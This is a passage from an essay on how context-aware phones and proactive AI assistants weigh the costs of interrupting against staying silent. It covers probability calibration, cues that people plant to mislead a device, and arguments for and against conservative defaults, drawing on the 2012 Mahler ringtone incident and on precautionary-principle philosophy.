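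The vote is anonymous, and nobody knows whose phone is about to ring, so each person has to decide without knowing whether they are the owner or a bystander. An owner who would happily interrupt her friends therefore can't favour her own call.

Marti and Schmandt tested the rings with two groups of three people playing a card game. Every card laid down earned each player 5 cents, and anyone who took a phone call and answered a simple sum correctly earned 50 cents. If a call was equally likely to be for any of the three, letting it through was worth about 17 cents to each of them on average, so it made sense to veto a call if it would keep the group from laying down more than about three cards. The players vetoed 8 of 15 calls during games and 3 of 15 between games.

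The pattern is encouraging, but 30 calls and six people are very little evidence. Even if the players had been equally likely to veto in both periods, there would be about a 6% chance that at least eight of the 11 vetoes came during games.

A veto also doesn't reflect how strongly anyone feels, so one person's mild irritation can block a call that the owner badly needs. The risk grows with the size of the group. If each person has a 5% chance of objecting, three people will block 14% of calls and 60 mourners will block 95%. Making 60 finger rings vibrate during a eulogy would also interrupt it. Marti and Schmandt suggest requiring a majority or giving some people's votes more weight, though weighted votes would mean giving up anonymity.

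One participant feared that strangers on a bus could disable her phone, though the conversation sensors should prevent this. Another worried that someone might veto a call from a hospital. The researchers replied that the finished system would also talk to the caller, listen for words such as "hospital" and override the veto. The caller needs something like this because he has as much at stake as anyone in the room but has no ring with which to influence the decision.

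### Whether disrespect has a price

Some people will object that a ringtone during a eulogy disrespects the dead man and his family, and that disrespect can't be weighed against a late grocery delivery. The literature on phones gives this view some support because it describes disturbance in terms of territory, and invading someone's territory can wrong them even if it does them very little harm. Toch and colleagues describe disturbance as friction between the user's personal territory and the public territory around it, and they quote the sociologist Christian Licoppe, who writes of phones invading people's territory.

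Willingness to pay seems an especially poor measure of the harm from an interruption. A rich mourner can offer more than a poor one to keep the service quiet, so a phone that adds up dollars will give the rich mourner's grief more weight. Asking people what they would pay can also offend them. A widow who would never accept $500 to let a phone interrupt her husband's eulogy may also refuse to name a sum for preventing it, because she thinks nobody should have to pay for decent behaviour.

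These are good reasons not to use dollars, but weaker reasons not to compare the two errors at all. Any rule the phone follows implies how much worse one error is than the other, as does a cap on one error rate. People also make this comparison themselves. A mourner whose daughter is in labour may keep her phone on, and most of the congregation would forgive her if it rang.

Adopting an absolute rule against ringing at funerals still requires weighing a ring at a funeral against a missed call. The probability of a funeral is never zero, so a rule that forbade any risk of ringing at one would keep the phone permanently silent. The rule therefore needs a probability threshold above which the phone stays silent. A threshold of 5%, for example, implies that a ring at a funeral is 19 times as bad as a missed call, a much lower ratio than many defenders of the rule would accept.

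The objection still matters for how a designer should add up benefits and harms. If they are given numerical values and summed, enough small benefits always outweigh one large harm. Yet if a funeral were certainly in progress, few people would think a phone should ring because 300 advertisers each had something slightly useful to say. A designer can respect this judgment by ignoring trivial calls during a known ceremony, however many there are, and using the ratio only when it is uncertain whether a ceremony is in progress.

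It may be better to ask people how many ordinary missed calls they would accept to prevent one ring at a funeral. Their answers give the ratio between the two harms directly, and rich people's answers don't count for more. The question will still puzzle people who have never thought about it, and a designer would have to ask mourners and callers as well as phone owners.

### How one error changes the cost of the next

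So far this section has treated the cost of each error as fixed, but people react to errors. A user who gets tired of them switches the feature off and loses all its later benefits. *Predicting Human Interruptibility* notes that turning off a phone blocks critical calls along with trivial ones, and that people forget to turn it back on. In the data from Grandhi and colleagues, a ringer left off caused 32% of the accidentally missed calls that people were unhappy about. They suggest that a quiet setting should expire, with a prompt for the owner to choose whether to keep it.

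A designer can include this risk in the cost of an error. If an error has a probability *q* of making the user switch the feature off, and the feature's future benefits are worth *V*, its full cost is

immediate cost + *q* × *V*

Suppose a feature that mutes the phone at funerals would prevent another 300 units of cost over its life, and each needless mute has a 1% chance of making the owner switch the feature off. A needless mute then costs 1 + 0.01 × 300 = 4 units. If ringing at a funeral costs 200, the threshold for muting rises from 0.5% to about 2%, so a phone that estimates a 1.2% chance of a funeral should now ring. In the earlier example, the phone muted about 80 ordinary calls for each call at a funeral. At a 1% risk per needless mute, the feature has a 45% chance of still being on after 80 of them.

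An unwanted ring has later consequences too. Someone whose phone has rung at a funeral may keep it on silent for good, and Khalil and Connelly note that people who do this miss many important calls. The cost assigned to the ring should include those missed calls, which pushes the threshold back down.

Which effect is larger depends partly on what the user notices. An owner who never learns that her phone silenced a call has no reason to switch the feature off, so *q* may be close to zero for that error even when the call mattered, but she will notice a spoken reminder at the wrong moment. A maker that wants people to keep a feature on therefore has an incentive to prefer errors that users don't notice, whether or not they do less harm.

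The evidence on how quickly people lose patience is indirect. In the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, unprepared people using the version that missed most requests rated their acceptance 0.8 points lower after 20 emails than before, on a seven-point scale. Acceptance fell by only 0.2 points among those who had first tried a slider for choosing between missed requests and needless highlights, although the researchers had decided the errors in advance. The groups had only 23 and 18 people. Khalil and Connelly's students judged the phone's setting inappropriate or inexact for 13% of the calls they evaluated, but all said they would use such a feature. They had chosen the settings themselves, which the researchers think made the mistakes easier to predict and forgive.

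In a second survey by Kay and colleagues, 22 people rated the rain forecasts of weather services they used, and then rated imaginary forecasts of known accuracy. They found the real forecasts more acceptable than imaginary ones of the same accuracy. This could mean that surveys exaggerate how much real errors will bother people. But the participants rated only services they were still using, so anyone who had given up on a service because of its errors would not have rated it.

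None of these studies followed people until they switched a feature off, so none can give a value for *q*. A phone maker could estimate it from its own records by comparing how often users switch the feature off in the days after an error with how often they do so at other times.

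## Whether the agent's probabilities can be trusted

Even if a phone maker measures the harm from each error perfectly, its phones may still ring at funerals, because the cost rule compares a threshold with the phone's own estimate of the probability of a funeral, and that estimate can be wrong. When the threshold is as low as 0.5%, even a small error in the estimate can change the decision.

### Small distortions near a low threshold

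In the earlier example, a ring at a funeral costs 200, a needless mute costs 1, and the probability of a funeral given the cues is 1.2%, so the phone should mute. Suppose the software is *overconfident*, meaning that its estimates are too close to 0% or 100%. For example, it might multiply the correct log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by 1.25. A correct 60% then becomes 62%, which makes no difference to a phone with a 50% threshold. But a correct 1.2% becomes 0.4%, which is below this phone's 0.5% threshold for muting, so it rings. Over 81 such calls, one of them at a funeral, ringing every time costs 200, while muting every time would cost 80.

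Overly cautious estimates can do more damage. Suppose a programmer never lets the software report less than 1%, reasoning that nothing is certain. Every estimate is then above the muting threshold, so the phone never rings. Over 4,000 calls with one at a funeral, the total error cost is 3,999, compared with 200 for a phone that never mutes.

Engineers often correct such distortions with *temperature scaling*, which divides all the log-odds by one number, the temperature. They choose the number that makes the estimates best fit the outcomes in a set of labelled cases. The overconfident phone needs a temperature of 1.25. To find it, however, the maker needs labelled cases near the threshold, which are hard to collect because funerals are rare.

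### How many calls a test would need

A tester can check a phone's calibration by taking calls to which it gave about the same probability of coming at a funeral and counting how many did. Suppose the phone put 900 calls at 1.2%. If that is accurate, about 11 should have come at funerals. If the real rate is only 0.5%, four or five should have. If the tester requires at least nine calls at funerals to pass the phone, a phone with the lower rate will wrongly pass about 4% of the time, and an accurate phone will wrongly fail about 22% of the time.

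At ten calls a day, one phone would take about 12 years to collect those 900 calls. Even if every funeral produces the right cues, only about 2% of all calls come with them, so the phone must receive about 44,000 calls. A thousand owners could supply the calls in less than a week, but someone would have to ask them where they were during each call, and the result would be an average over owners as different as undertakers and students.

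It is also hard to show that the phone is right to let a call ring. If a tester checks *n* calls and finds no funerals, the real rate of funerals could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate of 0.5% therefore takes about 600 calls with no funerals. With 233 such calls, the tester could rule out only rates above 1.3%.

An easier method is to record 100 funerals and a few thousand ordinary occasions separately, then adjust the agent's probabilities for how often funerals actually occur. This works only if the recordings resemble the occasions where the phone will be used.

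### PRISM's two probabilities

The test in *PRISM*, which applies the cost rule to offers of help, has 233 clips. They are logs of events during coding, writing and daily life, not sensor recordings of ceremonies. For each event, the system estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that she would accept an offer. It makes the offer if

p(accept) ≥ C(alarm) / (C(alarm) + p(need) × C(missed))

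where C(alarm) is the cost of a false alarm and C(missed) the cost of missed help. Suppose missed help is twice as bad. If the user certainly needs help, the system speaks when acceptance is at least 33% likely. If the chance of need is 50%, acceptance must be at least 50% likely, and if it is 10%, at least 83%.

The formula multiplies the probabilities of need and acceptance as if they were independent. But a programmer whose code has just crashed is surely more likely to accept help than one whose code works, so the rule tends to understate the cost of staying silent.

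When the estimated probability of acceptance is within 10 percentage points of the threshold, the system runs a second, slower check. The second check ran in about 11% of cases and raised F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100, from 83.1 to 88.2. The idea is sensible, but the same margin would not suit a phone with a 0.5% threshold, because it would cover every estimate up to 10.5% and so nearly every call. The designer would have to measure the margin in odds instead.

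The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples from a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. Their "false-alarm rate" is the share of offers that were unwanted.

| Model | Recall | Unwanted share of offers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 73.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 98.9% | 22.9% |

The gap between PRISM and GPT-4o is large, but GPT-4o was already an old model by February 2026, when the paper appeared. DeepSeek-R1 closed most of the gap without PRISM. Three language models, including DeepSeek-R1 itself, decided by majority vote which offers were welcome. Human judges found a similar difference between DeepSeek-R1 (29.7%) and PRISM (25.9%).

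When an agent's probabilities are uncalibrated, a designer who carefully works out the error costs may do worse than one who ignores them. In an experiment with the untrained model's uncalibrated estimates, a fixed threshold of 0.5 reached an F1 of 80.7, compared with 46.8 for a threshold derived from the costs and 70.3 for one that also varied with the estimated need. The researchers conclude that a better rule needs calibrated estimates.

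The experiment's result is harder to interpret than it looks. The cost-derived threshold cut recall from 92% to 39%, so it must have been above 0.5. Under the formula above, that happens only if a false alarm costs more than missed help, but the paper doesn't state the costs used for this experiment. An appendix also inverts the formula, so that greater need makes an offer less likely, and according to a footnote, all reported results use this version. The footnote may refer only to a summary score, because in other tests the trained system correctly made fewer unwanted offers as their cost rose. Still, the inverted formula could have caused some of the drop in recall.

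The benefit from calibration is much smaller in a cleaner comparison. Applying temperature scaling to the trained model raised F1 from 85.1 to 86.6 and reduced the unwanted share of offers from 25.2% to 22.9%. It also reduced the average gap between the estimates and the real frequencies from 21.5 to 12.2 percentage points for need, and from 13.2 to 7.4 for acceptance.

The system could tolerate gaps that large because its thresholds were in the middle of the range. The researchers tried cost ratios from 1:4 to 1.2:1, which give thresholds between 20% and 55% when need is certain. An error of 7.4 points often won't change the decision at those thresholds, but it is 15 times the phone's threshold. Errors may be smaller than average among very low estimates, but 233 clips are too few to show whether they are.

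### Scores from glasses and earphones

Agents that use wearable sensors often produce a score instead of a probability. *ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for smart glasses and earphones. One model turns the video into a short description, and another turns speech into text. A language model reads both, along with phone notifications and facts about the user, and rates the need for help from 1 to 5. The agent acts if the score is 3 or more.

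The test set has 1,000 samples from nine everyday scenarios, such as work and casual conversation. People wrote 200 of the samples as text, and language models generated the rest from these examples. A smaller set of 300 adds real video and sound, much of it stock footage that matches the descriptions. The rates in the table are shares of all samples, and the last two rows show an earlier method that relies on instructions without extra training.

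| Model | Input | False alarms | Missed help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextAgent with Qwen2.5-7B | Text | 9.1% | 1.3% |
| ContextAgent with Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| ContextAgent with Llama-3.1-8B | Video and sound | 10% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions only | Text | 30.6% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, instructions only | Text | 4.4% | 41.1% |

Llama's rate of missed help more than doubled when it was given real video and sound instead of written descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions had made the task easier. In the last two rows, the same method led one model to intervene far too often and the other far too seldom. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean the same thing from both models, so the scores can't be read as probabilities.

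A designer could turn the scores into probabilities by counting how often people wanted help at each level, but five levels give at most five probabilities. If a phone used the same scale to rate how likely it was to be at a funeral, a quiet church with a 1.2% chance and a supermarket with a 0.01% chance would probably both score 1, although the phone should mute only in the church.

In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a similar agent on working glasses. The agent always monitors location, motion and sound, but to save power it normally takes a picture only once a minute. It takes one every five seconds if the user is moving, talking or near a place of interest, or if it has just judged that she needs help. It also acts on a score of 3 or more, and users can change the cut-off.

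Twenty volunteers wore cameras during their daily routines and marked the moments when they wanted help. ProAgent was right 83.3% of the time, so about one decision in six was either a false alarm or a miss. The recordings came to 6,025 five-second samples, with about 28 marked moments in each 25-minute session. These figures are consistent with one session per volunteer, in which case people wanted help in only about 9% of the samples. If the 83.3% covers all the samples, an agent that never spoke would have been right 91% of the time, and at least 440 of ProAgent's roughly 1,000 errors would have been false alarms, since there were only about 560 moments it could have missed.

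In a later survey, 85% of the volunteers nonetheless said they would be willing to use the system, and 75% said it was not intrusive. The researchers note that people sometimes welcomed help they had not marked as needed, such as a reminder to stand up after sitting for a long time, so some of the false alarms may have been good suggestions. This complicates calibration. If how often people mark a moment as needing help differs from how often they are glad of the help afterwards, an estimate cannot match both.

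### Sensors against human observers

An agent with poor estimates may still judge as well as a person. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested this in offices between 2003 and 2005. For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues recorded 602 hours of video and sound in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer asked them aloud to rate how interruptible they were from 1 (most) to 5 (least). Assistants then watched the recordings and noted what simple sensors could have detected, such as whether anyone was talking or using the phone. The resulting model told the least interruptible moments from the rest with 78.1% accuracy.

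In a 2005 article with the same title, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues showed clips from these recordings to 40 people and asked them to imagine walking in. In *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2004), Fogarty, Hudson and Lai replaced the assistants' notes with real microphones, motion detectors and switches on doors and phones, and tested these with ten employees of a corporate research laboratory.

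| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "interruptible" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 human observers | 76.9% | 70.6% |
| Simulated sensors (2005 model) | 82.4% | 68% |
| Real sensors | 79.5% | 70.1% |

The comparison somewhat favours the sensors, because the observers were strangers to the administrators and saw only 15 or 30 seconds, while the model had learned from the same four people's ratings and used up to five minutes of data. But the extra 15 seconds did not make the observers more accurate, and those who felt surest of their judgements did no better than the others. The observers also tended to overestimate interruptibility, rating the administrators as more interruptible than the administrators had rated themselves 50.5% of the time and as less interruptible 18.7% of the time. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt someone may see that person as available.

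A visitor can correct a bad first guess about whether someone can be interrupted. If the person at the desk avoids eye contact and keeps typing, the visitor can back out of the doorway. A phone can't correct its guess in this way, because the ringtone has already interrupted the person.

The accuracy figures also don't show how often the model made the more serious error. With the real sensors, it missed 157 of the 292 moments that the employees rated least interruptible, and wrongly flagged only 43 of the other 683. A phone that followed this model would ring at more than half of the worst moments, even though the model was more accurate than the human observers.

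The obvious remedy is to make the system more cautious. Hudson and colleagues tried this with a model that predicted the full rating from 1 to 5, and we can work out from their published results how much is lost by being more cautious.

| When the system interrupts | Wrong interruptions | Needless delays |
|---|---|---|
| When it predicts 1 to 4 | 70 | 99 |
| Only when it predicts 1 | 13 | 387 |
| Never | 0 | 457 |

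The second setting is better than the first if a wrong interruption is more than about 5 times as bad as a needless delay, but above about 5.4 times, never interrupting is better still. The model could not pick out moments that were safe enough. Whatever rating it predicted, there was at least a 13% chance that the administrator had chosen the least interruptible rating. With a 0.5% threshold, this system would never interrupt anyone.

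### Unfamiliar customs and places

Most of these tests used people and activities similar to those in the training data. Even a well-calibrated agent may give bad estimates when it encounters data of a different kind, a change engineers call *distribution shift*.

The cues that predict interruptibility can shift even within a single building. In the study by Fogarty and colleagues, a phone off the hook was the best sign that managers did not want to be interrupted, but only the fourth most useful sign for researchers, who spent more time programming. Interns shared offices, so nearby talk might not involve them, and the model for interns relied on noise over half an hour rather than a minute or so. Hudson and colleagues left the study of other jobs and cultures to future work.

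The newer systems performed well under moderate shifts. PRISM's F1 was 85.1 on coding and 81.4 on writing, which was scarce in its training data, and temperature scaling raised the writing score to 82.6. ContextAgent reached up to 90.9% accuracy on three scenarios left out of its training, and ProAgent reached 81.6% on shopping and commuting, which were left out of its training. But the new scenarios were probably similar to the familiar ones, since people want a bus timetable at a bus stop for much the same reasons they want a price comparison in a shop. No agent was tested in a setting where a familiar cue meant something else.

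A brass band could be such a cue. Suppose a phone has learned from quiet funerals that loud brass music is ten times less likely at a funeral than elsewhere. When it detects a band, it will estimate the probability of a funeral at about 0.0025%. If its owner lives in a neighbourhood where the same music is 100 times more likely at a funeral than elsewhere, the correct probability is about 2.4%, nearly a thousand times higher. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it preserves the order of the estimates, and the phone has rated the jazz funeral less likely to be a funeral than an ordinary afternoon in the kitchen.

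Probabilities that are accurate on average can be wrong for a particular group. Suppose a phone maker tests all the calls that its phones gave a 1.2% chance of coming during a funeral, and finds that 1.2% of them did. The rate could still be 1.3% for nine-tenths of these calls and 0.3% for the rest, which went to people who often sit in quiet churches for other reasons. The phones would be calibrated overall but would wrongly mute every call in the smaller group. To discover this, the maker would have to think of testing that group separately, and would again need hundreds of calls from that group alone.

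### Cues that someone has planted

The discussion so far has not considered people who want the agent to be wrong. In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a television advert in which an actor asked Google's voice assistant what a Whopper burger was. Google Home speakers in viewers' homes picked up the question and began to read out an answer from Wikipedia. The speakers recognised the words correctly but mistook a voice on television for a person in the room.

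People could also plant cues to keep an agent quiet. A cinema owner might broadcast a wireless signal that resembles a church's, or a controlling husband might put a false funeral in his wife's calendar so that she misses calls from her friends. A lower threshold for restraint makes this easier. The table assumes the usual base rate of one call in 4,000.

| How much worse ringing at a funeral is than a needless mute | Threshold | How much likelier the planted cues must be at a funeral than elsewhere |
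|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 4,000 times |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 400 times |
| 200 times | 0.5% | 20 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 4 times |

An attacker would have to fake nearly conclusive evidence of a funeral to pass a 50% threshold, but a recording of organ music might be enough to pass a 0.5% threshold. The designer chose the low threshold to protect mourners, but it also lets anyone with a loudspeaker silence the phone. The victim is also less likely to notice the attack than Burger King's viewers were, because silenced calls leave little trace.

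Raising the threshold would make the phone harder to silence, but it would also make it ring at more real funerals. A more precise defence is to count fakes when estimating a cue's strength. Suppose a calendar entry for a funeral is present during half of all calls at funerals and, by honest mistake, during one in 10,000 other calls. The entry is then 5,000 times more likely at a funeral and raises the probability of a funeral to 56%, so the phone mutes. If the husband's false entries cover 5% of his wife's ordinary calls, an entry is only about ten times more likely at a funeral. The probability falls to 0.25%, and the phone should ring.

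That adjustment restores most of her calls, but the phone can no longer rely on the calendar at a real funeral, so it will ring there too unless other cues are strong enough to keep it silent.

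## Arguments for and against conservative defaults

A designer who can't trust a phone's probabilities still has to choose a default, meaning what the phone does when it is unsure. The usual advice is that it should hold back. Set out as an argument, the case for restraint is:

1. Intruding on some settings does serious harm that nobody can undo.
2. Holding back costs little, and people can repair the damage afterwards.
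3. The agent often cannot tell whether it is in one of these settings.
4. So it should hold back when it is unsure.

A famous interruption by a phone in 2012 is a good test of this argument, because people who disagreed about how the phone should have behaved could each claim that their preferred behavior was the cautious one.

### The alarm that stopped Mahler's Ninth

On 10 January 2012, an iPhone in the front row began playing its marimba ringtone when the New York Philharmonic was 13 bars from the end of Mahler's Ninth Symphony, according to Slipped Disc's *Mahler's 9th is stopped by a ringtone (update)*. The conductor, Alan Gilbert, stopped the orchestra, and the phone kept ringing while the audience jeered at its owner. ABC News' *Ringtone Halts New York Philharmonic Mid-Song* reports that Gilbert asked the man whether the phone was off and would stay off, and resumed only after he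 nodded.

The owner, a business executive who had subscribed to the orchestra for 20 years, believed he had silenced the phone. His company had given it to him the day before to replace a BlackBerry. In a New York Times article reposted to a mailing list (Merkin, 2012, *NYPO Mahler 9th interrupted by cell phone*), he says he did not know that an alarm was set or that it would sound in silent mode. Like the people around him, he pressed some buttons to be sure, and the noise stopped. His wife found the alarm in the settings on the way home.

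The phone followed a fixed rule, under which the switch on its side silenced calls and messages but not alarms. An O'Reilly guide to the iPhone warned readers about this exception. Because the phone had not inferred anything about concerts, the incident is no evidence of how well sensors recognise a performance. But Apple had to choose one behaviour for every silenced phone without knowing which were in concert halls and which on bedside tables, and the designer of an agent that is uncertain about its situation has the same problem.

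Technology writers argued about Apple's choice within days. Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, defended it, arguing that if the switch silenced everything, thousands of people would oversleep every day because they went to bed without noticing that their phones were still on silent. Andy Ihnatko disagreed strongly, saying that mute should silence everything, including alarms. He thought it better for people to be annoyed with themselves for a mistake than with a device for making the wrong choice unprompted. Marco Arment, a software developer, argued in *Designing “Mute”* that the owner had given the phone two conflicting commands. Apple's rule was to silence sounds the user had not asked for, such as ringtones, and allow sounds the user had asked for.

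Gruber's "thousands" is a guess, but his argument doesn't depend on an exact figure. Suppose silencing alarms would make 3,000 people a day oversleep, doing each of them 50 units of harm, and that an alarm in a full hall does 1 unit of harm to each of 2,700 people. One interrupted concert is then as bad as 54 people oversleeping, so silencing all alarms would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than about 55 such interruptions a day. Gruber does assume that people wouldn't learn, whereas many would check the switch at bedtime after oversleeping once. But they would also lose the ability to silence messages overnight and still wake to an alarm, a useful option that Dr. Drang (2012) describes in *The mute switch and the missing feature*.

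Arment's defence is weaker here because the owner had not asked for the alarm, which someone had set by accident. Apple's rule treats an alarm on the phone as evidence that the user wants to hear it, but that evidence can be wrong, just as a calendar entry can be for a cancelled meeting. Rowan Simpson, in *Alarm Mode != Silent* (2012), denies that the commands conflicted. He compares the switch to the "alarm" position on a bedside clock, which keeps the clock quiet until the alarm is due. The comparison describes the software correctly, but it did not help the owner, who was on his second day with the phone. Simpson also thought the icon for the mode was confusing.

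Apple kept the exception and widened it in iOS 26, which lets other companies' apps sound alarms that override silent mode (*iOS 26*, 2025). Previously, only Apple's own Clock app could do this. The other apps must first get the user's permission through a dialog (WWDC Notes, *Wake up to the AlarmKit API*, 2025).

### How well the premises hold

The concert gives only partial support to the first premise, that intrusion does serious and irreversible harm. Gilbert went back to an earlier point in the score, finished the symphony to applause, and later accepted the owner's apology. But replaying the passage could not restore the hush that more than an hour of music had created, and the owner said he had not slept for two days. The premise is more convincing for recordings, because once a note-taker has emailed a private conversation to someone, nobody can make that person forget it.

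Time magazine's account of the concert ends with an everyday version of the second premise, that the world will go on if readers switch their phones off for two hours. That is true for most concert-goers on most evenings, but people can repair the damage from a silenced phone only if they find out about it while the message still matters. An alarm that should have gone off at seven, for example, is useless at nine. Gruber (2007) describes how the software developer Dave Winer thought his iPhone was broken because it had stopped ringing, when he had turned the ringer off. Chang and Tang, in *Investigating Mobile Users’ Ringer Mode Usage and Attentiveness and Responsiveness to Communication*, found that people were less likely to attend to a message immediately when the phone gave no signal. The email users in Kocielnik's experiment preferred needless highlights to missed requests.

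Silencing a phone may also distract its owner. Penn State's *Turning phones on silent may increase phone checking* reports that 138 iPhone users checked their phones an average of 98.2 times a day when the phones were completely silent, compared with 52.9 times when sound and vibration were on. People usually choose their own ringer mode, so the difference may arise because those who check constantly have less need of a ringtone. But if silence does cause some of the checking, an agent that mutes the phone unpredictably could be worse than a manual switch, because the owner would never know whether she was missing calls and might keep looking at the screen during the service the agent was meant to protect.

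The third premise is true of a quiet church on a Tuesday afternoon but was hardly true at the Philharmonic, because the phone was in a well-known concert hall in the evening with its switch set to silent. Craig Hockenberry, another developer, proposed using such cues in *Homebase*. The user would mark home as a safe place, which the phone would recognise by GPS or Wi-Fi. On a silenced phone, alarms would sound there and only vibrate elsewhere. This would have kept the alarm from interrupting the concert and prevented most of the oversleeping that worried Gruber. It would also replace a fixed rule with an inference from location, so a traveller who silenced her phone in a hotel might sleep through her alarm.

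Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless the designer specifies how unsure the agent must be before it holds back, since a rule triggered by any doubt would keep the phone silent permanently. If the designer specifies that probability, how serious the harm is, and how little is lost by holding back, the argument is the same as the threshold rule. A separate conservative default is useful mainly when the designer can't supply those figures.

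### Three meanings of "conservative"

People who recommend a conservative default may mean that the agent should do as little as possible, avoid the worst outcome, or keep to the user's last explicit instruction. These policies can lead to different actions.

| Situation | Do least | Avoid the worst outcome | Keep the last explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone set to ring receives a call, possibly at a funeral | Stay silent | Stay silent to protect a eulogy, or ring in case a parent is dying | Ring |
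| A recorder is running, and the talk may have turned private | Stop | Stop, unless the recording may be needed as evidence of a threat | Keep recording |
| A watch with emergency calling switched on detects a hard fall and no movement | Don't call | Call | Call |

"Do least" is a poor general rule because an emergency caller that does least may let someone die. For the recorder, it isn't clear what doing least means, since stopping reduces what the device does but continuing requires no new action. If a meeting ends and two people stay behind to discuss a colleague, a designer who thinks caution means avoiding changes will let the recorder run, while one who thinks it means avoiding activity will stop it.

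Avoiding the worst outcome depends on which disasters the designer thinks of, and it can also rule out an action that might prevent one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying for poorly understood reasons. A treatment might save it, or the lake might recover or die regardless. The lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the treatment's side effects as a loss of 5. The worst result of treating the lake is a loss of 17, against 12 for doing nothing, so the minimax rule is to do nothing. Minimax regret, which compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight, favours treatment. Treating the lake is at most 5 worse than the best choice, when the treatment makes no difference, whereas doing nothing is 7 worse if treatment would have saved the lake.

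Under a literal minimax rule, the watch would also not call an ambulance. The worst possible outcome is that the crew makes a wasted journey and the wearer dies anyway, which can happen only if the watch calls. Few people who say an agent should avoid the worst outcome would accept this. They probably mean it should prevent the worst harm it can, which is closer to minimax regret.

A rule of following the last explicit instruction gives results that depend on the order of the instructions, though it seems modest. The man at the Philharmonic silenced his phone after the alarm was set, so under this rule the phone should have stayed quiet. Someone who sets an alarm at ten and silences her phone at eleven, to stop messages from waking her, would oversleep. If she had silenced it in a cinema and then set the alarm at bedtime, the alarm should sound. Neither Ihnatko's rule nor Apple's depends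 on this order. An old instruction may also no longer reflect what the user wants, as when she starts a recorder for a meeting and forgets about it.

### When both choices carry risk

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects to a strong version of the principle, which requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that action and inaction both carry risks. Lengthy drug testing protects patients from dangerous medicines but keeps useful ones from people who need them. A ban on asbestos leads manufacturers to use substitutes, some of which may cause cancer. In both cases the principle forbids the precaution as well as the original risk.

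Muting a phone can do harm in the same two ways. The owner may miss a call from a hospital, which is a lost benefit. She may also stop trusting automatic muting and keep her phone off all day, which replaces one risk with another.

Sunstein also explains why people overlook such risks. They mind losing something they have more than failing to gain something of equal value, and they worry more about dangers that come easily to mind. A ringtone takes away a silence that everyone in the hall was enjoying, while a silenced call only withholds news that the phone's owner didn't know was coming. The Philharmonic alarm is also much easier to remember than missed calls, and the press reports intrusions more readily.

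Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein is attacking a straw man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Case studies of asbestos and other hazards show that regulators did great harm by waiting for proof. This is a fair defense of precaution in environmental policy, but it doesn't show that the risks of acting and not acting are unequal for phones, or which risk is greater.

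Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, agrees that precaution is defensible but finds several common defences inadequate. One is to ignore dangers that fall below a minimum standard of evidence. This defence fails if the precaution's own dangers also meet the standard. Another is to consider only the danger that is salient in context, such as infection when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics. Steel objects that there is no good reason to ignore antibiotic resistance. The same objection applies to a designer who ignores missed calls.

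A third defence is that the duty not to do harm is stronger than the duty to help. Steel points out that a regulation is itself an action, so the harm it does counts too. Likewise, muting a phone whose owner has left the ringer on is an action, since it overrides her choice. The defence works better for an agent deciding whether to start recording, because not starting is an omission.

Steel's own solution is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he allows different versions for different contexts if each meets both conditions.

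Suppose a designer forbids any action with at least a 1% chance of seriously harming someone. A phone with a 1.2% chance of being at a funeral must not ring. But if 2% of calls are urgent, it must not mute them either, so the rule forbids both options, which is Sunstein's complaint. The designer could narrow the precaution by muting only callers who are not on a list of close family, schools and hospitals. If 0.2% of these callers' calls are urgent, the rule permits muting them and still forbids letting them ring. Muting them also does less harm than switching the phone off.

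If 10% of calls from a school are urgent, the rule still forbids both ringing and muting. Steel's procedure uses the weakest standard of evidence that produces no contradiction. For school calls, the designer could raise the standard from 1% to 2%. The rule would then allow ringing but still forbid muting, so the phone would ring.

This is the strongest reply to Sunstein, because it shows that a cautious rule can account for risks on both sides and still give an answer. But to apply the rule, the designer had to estimate the probability of each harm. With those estimates, the cost rule would usually do better, because it also weighs how serious each harm is, while the 1% standard treats an interrupted eulogy and a child's accident alike.

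The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's conditions for focusing on the worst case when probabilities are unavailable. The decision-maker must care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be realistic. A recorder that might capture a family's private grief can meet these conditions if the user would hardly miss the recording. A ringing phone usually can't, because its owner may care a great deal about a call. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision so easy that nearly any rule would give the same answer. This objection matters less for a designer who only needs a safe default for the easy cases.

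Toxicologists use another kind of precautionary default. Until they have better evidence, they often set the human dose at a hundredth of the dose found acceptable in animals. A phone designer who copied this margin would lower the 0.5% threshold to 0.005%. That is a fifth of the base rate of one funeral in 4,000 calls, so the phone would stay silent in most places. A large safety margin works for a chemical that people can easily do without, but a phone's owner loses something every time the phone wrongly stays silent.

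### Settings that people declare

If inference is unreliable and defaults are crude, people could tell the phone what setting they are in through a manual mode or a calendar entry, or the venue could send a signal. Avrahami, Gergle and colleagues (2007), in *Improving the match between callers and receivers*, point out that users have to remember to change a manual mode both before and after a meeting. Profiles for different activities are more flexible, but users must anticipate the situations as well as remember to switch.

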